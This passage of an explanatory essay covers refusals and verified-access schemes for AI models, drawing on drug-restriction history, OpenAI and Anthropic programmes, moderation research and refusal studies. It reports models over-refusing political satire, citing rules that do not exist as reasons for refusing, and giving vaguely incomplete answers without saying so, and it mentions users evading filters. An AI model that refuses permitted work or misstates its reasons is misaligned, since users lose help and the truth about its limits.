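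If people had switched to other methods, deaths from those methods should have risen. Hawton and colleagues found no sign of this, since deaths from other kinds of poisoning fell slightly too. But that decline suggests that some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) had found similar downward trends for aspirin and antidepressants, and doubted that the new packs explained the whole fall.

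The effect probably occurs because many people who overdose plan little and take whatever is already in the house. Even a minor obstacle can prevent an overdose if the crisis passes before the person gets round it.

Restrictions on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine, had a less encouraging result. From 2006, a US federal law put it behind the pharmacy counter, limited how much each customer could buy, and required buyers to show identification and sign a log. Many states had already introduced their own rules at different times. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) used the differences in timing to estimate that the state rules reduced the number of methamphetamine labs in a state by 36%. They found little evidence that people used less methamphetamine.

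The rules mostly affected people making small amounts at home. Larger producers, many of them in Mexico, didn't depend on American pharmacies and kept supplying the market. Home labs also partly recovered. In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office reported that lab incidents had risen again since 2007, in part because groups sent several people to buy the legal limit at different shops and pooled what they bought.

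The rules did some good, because fewer home labs still meant fewer fires and contaminated houses. But they also led many manufacturers to switch to phenylephrine, which could stay on the open shelf, and many people with colds took it for years to avoid the inconvenience. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted unanimously that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant when swallowed.

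### How trusted access works

Trusted access is meant to make the difficulty of getting access depend on who is applying. OpenAI began its programme for security work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. As of late November 2026, an independent researcher who wants to join goes through these steps:

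1. She takes out an eligible paid plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key holding a passkey that nobody can copy off it. A passkey on her phone doesn't count.
2. She proves her identity and that she is at least 18. OpenAI doesn't let her start this step until her account security is in order.
3. OpenAI reviews the application, and may consider what she plans to do and whether her work helps to protect others.
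4. If OpenAI approves her, she switches Daybreak on before making a request. In the Codex app, the switch is off by default, so her ordinary work stays under the ordinary safeguards.

OpenAI made the physical key compulsory during 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members without a key would return to ordinary access after September 1. OpenAI's later help page gave existing members until October 1.

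OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changed as of May 2026. A user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a flaw that was already public. The standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered a tool to check which versions were vulnerable. With trusted access, the same model built the demonstration and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the attack against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, went ahead with that request.

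OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two levels on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks. Only businesses can apply for Red, and Blue members still have the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore gets looser limits only on older models.

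Anthropic expanded its own scheme in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
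| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic includes its most capable security model, Claude Mythos 5.2, at every level but varies how much the safeguards allow. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone.

Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers, and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. An organisation waiting for a decision on a higher level gets the lower level it already qualifies for.

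The times in the table are targets, and Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. But AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. According to the newsletter, the researcher's published work and link to a known organisation probably explained the quick approval. A researcher without either might have waited longer or been turned down.

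Few published figures show how many people get access. The clearest are for Project Glasswing, an invitation-based Anthropic scheme whose members are moving to Specialized Access. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the scheme began in April with about 50 organisations. Anthropic said partners had already used its model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, though it is hard to tell how many they would have found without it. OpenAI named 17 participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight of them banks or other financial companies.

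Access for biology is generally narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI accepts only organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by the institution's staff, and a named person to oversee access. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone breaks the terms.

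### Where the cost is worth imposing

The two medicines and the sorting problem suggest four conditions for useful friction. It should apply to a narrow set of requests, the people it stops should have few other ways to get what they want, honest users should have a quick way through, and it should burden attackers more than honest users. These conditions lead to different conclusions for three kinds of request.

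| Condition | Designing pathogens | Writing exploits | Ordinary medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow target | Yes, few people need this help | Partly, since ordinary programming can look similar | No, almost everyone asks them |
| Few substitutes | Probably, for the most advanced help | For some months after a new model appears | No, pharmacists and websites answer them |
| Quick route for honest users | Weeks may be tolerable | Only if they enrol before an emergency | None that is worth the trouble |
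| Harder on attackers | Usually, but not for insiders or states | Often, if accounts are hard to steal | No |

The case for making access harder is strongest for pathogen design. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give an attacker biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and the possible harm is enormous. Research projects also take months or years, so a two-week review is a relatively small burden for a laboratory that applies early.

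Checking who is asking is especially useful when legitimate and harmful work look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that judges only the topic would have trouble distinguishing that project from an attempt to make a poison. A university can at least confirm that the project exists and that somebody supervises it.

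The check works less well against governments. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state can give its scientists real laboratories and job titles and plausible projects, so they can meet the check's requirements as easily as honest applicants.

Whether to restrict exploit writing is harder to decide. Professional testers have contracts, certifications and published work, which most criminals would find hard to imitate. But open-weight models catch up within months, so the restriction mainly delays attackers, and defenders can use that delay only if they are approved quickly. A two-day approval target therefore helps defenders more than a slightly more thorough review.

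Friction does little to protect people who ask ordinary medical questions. Someone wondering whether two common medicines are safe together won't upload a passport to ask, and may guess instead. An attacker would gain almost nothing from the answer. Anthropic's decision in August to let Fable 5 answer everyday health questions without verification was therefore better than requiring patients and doctors to get approval.

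A person who seems to be in crisis is an exception. If someone's messages suggest they may harm themselves, a chatbot can withhold details that would make self-harm easier and help them reach a crisis line or someone they trust. The paracetamol evidence gives some reason to think that even a small obstacle could help, because the danger may pass. But that evidence concerns a physical product, and a chatbot that abruptly stopped talking to the person could also do harm.

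### Shut out

These schemes clearly disadvantage people without an institution behind them. An independent researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, however good she is. If she works abroad, she may not get even the basic level, because Daybreak isn't available in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed possible reasons for refusing an applicant, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

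These restrictions have a purpose, because even an honest researcher poses a risk if her country's security services can order her to hand over her account. The lower levels still cover a lot of useful work, since Anthropic admits individual bug hunters and volunteers who maintain free software to Defense Access. It has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

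Credits don't help an outside researcher who can't get approval, though. As things stand, a criminal with a stolen company account could have more access than she does. The companies could let an established organisation sponsor her for one project with a fixed end date. The organisation would be responsible for how she uses the access. She would still need a sponsor, but not a permanent job with one.

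Applicants also give up privacy. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic requires data retention for its security scheme to look for misuse. By default, it keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this, and Anthropic is developing a way for others to keep the records on systems they control. Individuals have no such option. For a researcher who investigates government surveillance, a file linking her passport to her work may be more dangerous than a refused request.

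Retention is hard to give up entirely, because approval is weak evidence of what someone will do later. As an invented example, suppose a scheme has 20,000 members, and each year attackers steal one account in 1,000 while one member in 2,000 misuses or lends out her own. That makes 20 stolen accounts and 10 dishonest members. If physical keys prevent nine in ten thefts, two stolen accounts remain, but there are still 10 dishonest members. As sign-in security improves, people with genuine credentials make up a larger share of the problem.

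Biology offers some evidence of that problem. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reported that Anthropic had stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, more cautiously described examples in which the systems could have been used towards weapons development, and noted that the claim met some scepticism. If Anthropic is right, a scientific career does not prove good intentions, and monitoring has to continue after approval.

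Perhaps the most awkward objection concerns who makes these decisions. OpenAI can end an institution's biology access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check for Daybreak or explain why it failed. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed affected Daybreak Blue members, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting back in.

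Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and plans to run drug programmes. It has said it will work on diseases that other companies find unprofitable, which limits the overlap with their research. But it would still be developing medicines while deciding how much help other developers get from its best model. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, but a rejected applicant would have difficulty finding out if that had happened.

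A company needs to be able to cut off access quickly when it sees signs of an attack, but it doesn't need to be the only judge of who may start a research project. An independent panel could decide disputed applications, and companies could publish how many applicants they reject from universities, small firms and each country. Governments could also make the decision themselves by issuing licences, although foreign researchers might fare no better. When the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 after the June export controls, the first organisations to get it back were American.

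## Do people comply more with refusals they find fair?

A researcher who fails to get trusted access may still accept the decision if she thinks the company judged her fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler similarly argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey partly because they see the rules as legitimate, not only because they fear punishment.

In this account, people care about how an authority reaches its decision as well as whether they win. A driver may pay a parking fine willingly after a polite hearing, but stay angry about a cancelled fine if the official insulted her first. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice and usually divide it into four parts:

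- Voice: people can give their side before the decision, or ask someone to review it afterwards.
- Neutrality: the authority applies the same rule to everyone and decides on the facts.
- Respect: the authority treats people politely and takes their concerns seriously.
- Trustworthy motives: the authority seems to care about the people it affects and is honest about its reasons.

A chatbot that refuses a nurse's question about fatal overdoses can fail on all four. It may give her no chance to mention her job, answer a colleague who words the same question differently, imply that she wants to hurt someone, and give a false reason for refusing.

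The theory may not apply as well to chatbots. A chatbot user can switch apps more easily than a citizen can switch legal systems, so she has less need to accept a rule she dislikes. It is also hard to show from surveys about the law that a sense of fairness comes before compliance, since people who rarely break rules may see the police as fairer because they have had fewer unpleasant dealings with them.

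### Evidence from online moderation

Websites that remove users' posts offer a closer comparison, because researchers can see what those users do next. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 people a few hours after Reddit had removed something they posted. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. People who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to be willing to post again.

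Later post removals are a closer measure of rule-following than willingness to post again. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined them in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who got explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. A smaller study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the UF Warrington College of Business, also found fewer violations after a removal, especially when it was explained.

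These results fit Tyler's theory, but a simpler explanation is that users learn the rule from the removal notice. Someone who learns that a community bans links to shops can stop posting them while still thinking the ban is silly. Moderators may also explain removals mainly to users who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those users might have improved anyway.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined how compliance varies with who sends an explanation and how it is worded. They followed 9.3 million Reddit users after 11.8 million removals that came with an explanation between 2021 and 2025. They used each user's later activity to estimate the probability that the user had complied, meaning that the user neither posted far less nor repeatedly broke the rules.

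That probability was 4.5 percentage points higher on average after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 7.8 points higher than after one from an account shared by a team of moderators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as routinely applying a rule, and a person as judging them. If so, neutrality may matter more here than personal contact. But moderators probably leave the clearest cases to bots, which could also explain some of the difference. The pattern held within each type of violation, but a type such as "harmful content" includes both obvious and debatable cases.

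Wording mattered less consistently. Repeated rule-breaking was less common after messages with a warm tone and more common after longer messages. Zhou and colleagues also tested 480 ways the effect of wording might depend on the situation, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Because every user had received some explanation, the study can't show what would have happened without one.

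Experiments are better at isolating causes. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), researchers showed some Reddit users the relevant rules while they were still writing. Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of their posts than of other users'. Removals by human moderators did not measurably change.

Users who saw the guidance began 5.7% fewer posts, so some had probably given up on a post that broke the rules. But the researchers suspect that others changed a forbidden post just enough to get it past the filter, which would look like compliance to anyone who counted only the filter's removals.

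Asking people to reconsider seems to change their behaviour more than quietly overruling them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which Twitter asked people to think again before sending an offensive reply. They sent fewer such replies both at the time and later. In the paper's own two trials, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, filtering offensive content didn't change how users behaved. The Twitter prompt may have worked because it respected users by leaving the decision to them, but it may also have worked simply as a reminder.

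Enforcement can also reduce rule-breaking without seeming fair. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments to estimate the effect of automatic deletion. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting one reduced later rule-breaking in the thread, even by other people. This is probably because people couldn't reply in kind to a comment that had been deleted.

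Strict enforcement also makes some people leave. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied users affected by Reddit's mass ban of communities. They found that 15.6% left the site and the rest became 4.1% less toxic on average, though a small group became much more toxic.

### Which refusals do people prefer?

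Researchers have mostly asked people how they feel about AI refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine making a series of requests to a chatbot, each with a given motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine being a humorist compiling a book, or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a particular group. Each participant rated eight prewritten responses.

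The responses came in five styles: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered something related, and "partial compliance", which gave general information without the specifics. People liked the full answer best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Every kind of refusal lowered their ratings, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a bare refusal, which lowered them the most. Refusals that gave a reason were rated slightly higher than those that offered something related.

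The style of the response and how well it matched expectations affected ratings far more than the imagined motive did. Participants who imagined a malicious motive still reacted worse to refusals than those who imagined a harmless one. However, participants may not have stayed in character, and someone who only pretends to want something harmful loses nothing when a chatbot refuses.

The popularity of partial compliance fits poorly with Tyler's theory. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative and doesn't include a statement that it is a refusal. Like Fable 5's hidden limits, it can leave the user thinking she has the model's best answer. People gave lower ratings to the style closest to an openly incomplete answer, in which the chatbot declined to give specifics and offered related help. They may have preferred partial compliance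 because it gave them more information, or because they didn't notice that the chatbot had refused. Users have a fair chance to object or look elsewhere only if the chatbot tells them what it has left out.

Some refusals happen because the system lacks the knowledge to answer. These protect the user from a wrong answer, rather than protecting other people from the user. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate responses to 18 factual questions. The system declined zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups also got a brief reason, for example that the system had found conflicting information.

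People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When the system declined two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Refusing some questions didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

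If safety refusals work the same way, an explanation will do little to help a security engineer whose filter blocks one in five questions. But people may react differently to a safety refusal because it can suggest that they have done something wrong, which "I found conflicting information" does not.

Many safety refusals suggest that the user has asked for something wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 23% gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0–4%. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described it as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

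Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to this language. An ethical reason can be fair. A man who asks for a letter to frighten his former partner should hear that it would hurt her. But the same words are insulting to a novelist who wants such a letter for a character.

None of these three AI studies measured whether users later complied, tried a jailbreak or left. Users may rate a refusal highly and still reword their request, or accept one they dislike. Kireyev's chat logs do record what users did next, but he compared refusals with answers, not fair refusals with unfair ones.

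### When the stated reason is false

An explanation can help only if it is true. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how often explanations can be false. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board made each request five times.

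On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

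Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four.

The models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, and once said its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers about President Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for flyers about President Xi of China and claimed that it didn't produce protest flyers at all, but it wrote every flyer requested about Trump, Charles and Erdoğan.

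Some of the extra caution might be defensible. Someone in Thailand could go to prison for a flyer against the king, and a model may not have the user's location. But it could write the flyer and include a warning about the law, or refuse and give the law as the reason. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where such a flyer is legal.

If a model cites a rule that doesn't exist, a user can discover this in a minute by asking for the same flyer about another leader. She then has evidence that the model treats leaders unequally and that its explanation was wrong, so it fails on both neutrality and trustworthy motives. She may also start to doubt honest refusals on other subjects. If she doesn't check, she may waste time arguing against the false rule. The Board didn't study users' reactions, so how much trust they lose is unknown.

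The Board couldn't tell whether the pattern came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It tested the underlying models in English, with the cloud providers' additional filters off, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. Suzor, a Board member who describes the test in *An Export We Don't Want*, thinks insufficient checking could explain many of the results without deliberate censorship.

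When a model explains why it refused, it produces a plausible reason that may have little to do with the actual cause. Companies can explain a refusal more accurately when a separate safety classifier blocks the request, because the software can record which category the classifier chose and show the user a fixed message about it. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. In 2024, Meta adopted a similar recommendation for removed posts, and it now tells users when a government request led to the removal.

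### Would fairness make any difference to attackers?

A polite refusal from a chatbot won't stop a criminal who wants ransomware. The Reddit evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the average probability of compliance was 76.5% after removals for harmful or illegal content, compared with 87.8% after removals for formatting mistakes. They concluded that messages could stop serious offenders from taking part but could hardly persuade them to follow the rules.

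When attackers are rare, nearly everyone a filter blocks is a harmless user. The case for fair refusals depends on these users, since they are the ones who might accept a refusal, appeal or leave. A company still needs filters and investigations for attackers, however it words its refusals.

Explanations could also help attackers, as they may have helped the Reddit users who got past the filter. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals. An attacker learns almost nothing new from "I don't help with messages meant to frighten someone," but he learns what to change from "The phrase 'you'll regret this' triggered the filter." A company can therefore state the rule without describing how it detects violations.

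Hiding what triggers a filter hurts people whose requests it blocks by mistake. A programmer whose code contains the word "unsafe" would benefit from knowing that the word caused the block. For routine programming, the company could reasonably tell her, since an attacker who used this information to bypass the filter would gain only harmless help. When the filter blocks a request about pathogen design, the company should name only the general subject and offer a way to apply for access.

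### One refusal, rewritten three ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone, and it replies, "I can't help with that." The person asking may own the phone, or may be a man who wants to read his partner's messages. Each version of the reply below adds something to the previous one.

| Refusal | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| "I don't explain how to get past a phone's lock, because I can't tell whose phone it is." | Neutrality: a rule that applies to everyone, with the real reason for it |
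| "You may be locked out of your own phone, but I can't check that, so I don't explain this to anyone. I can take you through the manufacturer's official reset." | Respect and trustworthy motives: no accusation, and help with the likeliest problem |
| The same reply, plus: "If you think this rule is too strict, you can send your question to the team that reviews refusals." | Voice: a way to object |

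The official reset is a good alternative because it erases the phone. The owner can restore her files from a backup, while the man who wants his partner's messages gets nothing.

The wording is fair only if it is accurate. If the chatbot answers the same question when someone phrases it differently, the claim to treat everyone alike is false. If nobody reads the complaints, the last version is worse than the one before it, because it wastes the user's time and falsely implies that someone will listen. The longest version also isn't always the best. On Reddit, longer messages were associated with more repeated rule-breaking after serious violations, so one plain sentence is probably the better response to a request for ransomware.

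A company could test whether any of this changes behaviour by adapting the randomised experiment proposed for over-refusal. Three groups would each see a different version, and a fourth would see the bare refusal. Human reviewers would have to check a sample of the later conversations, because the filter can't count the requests that got past it.
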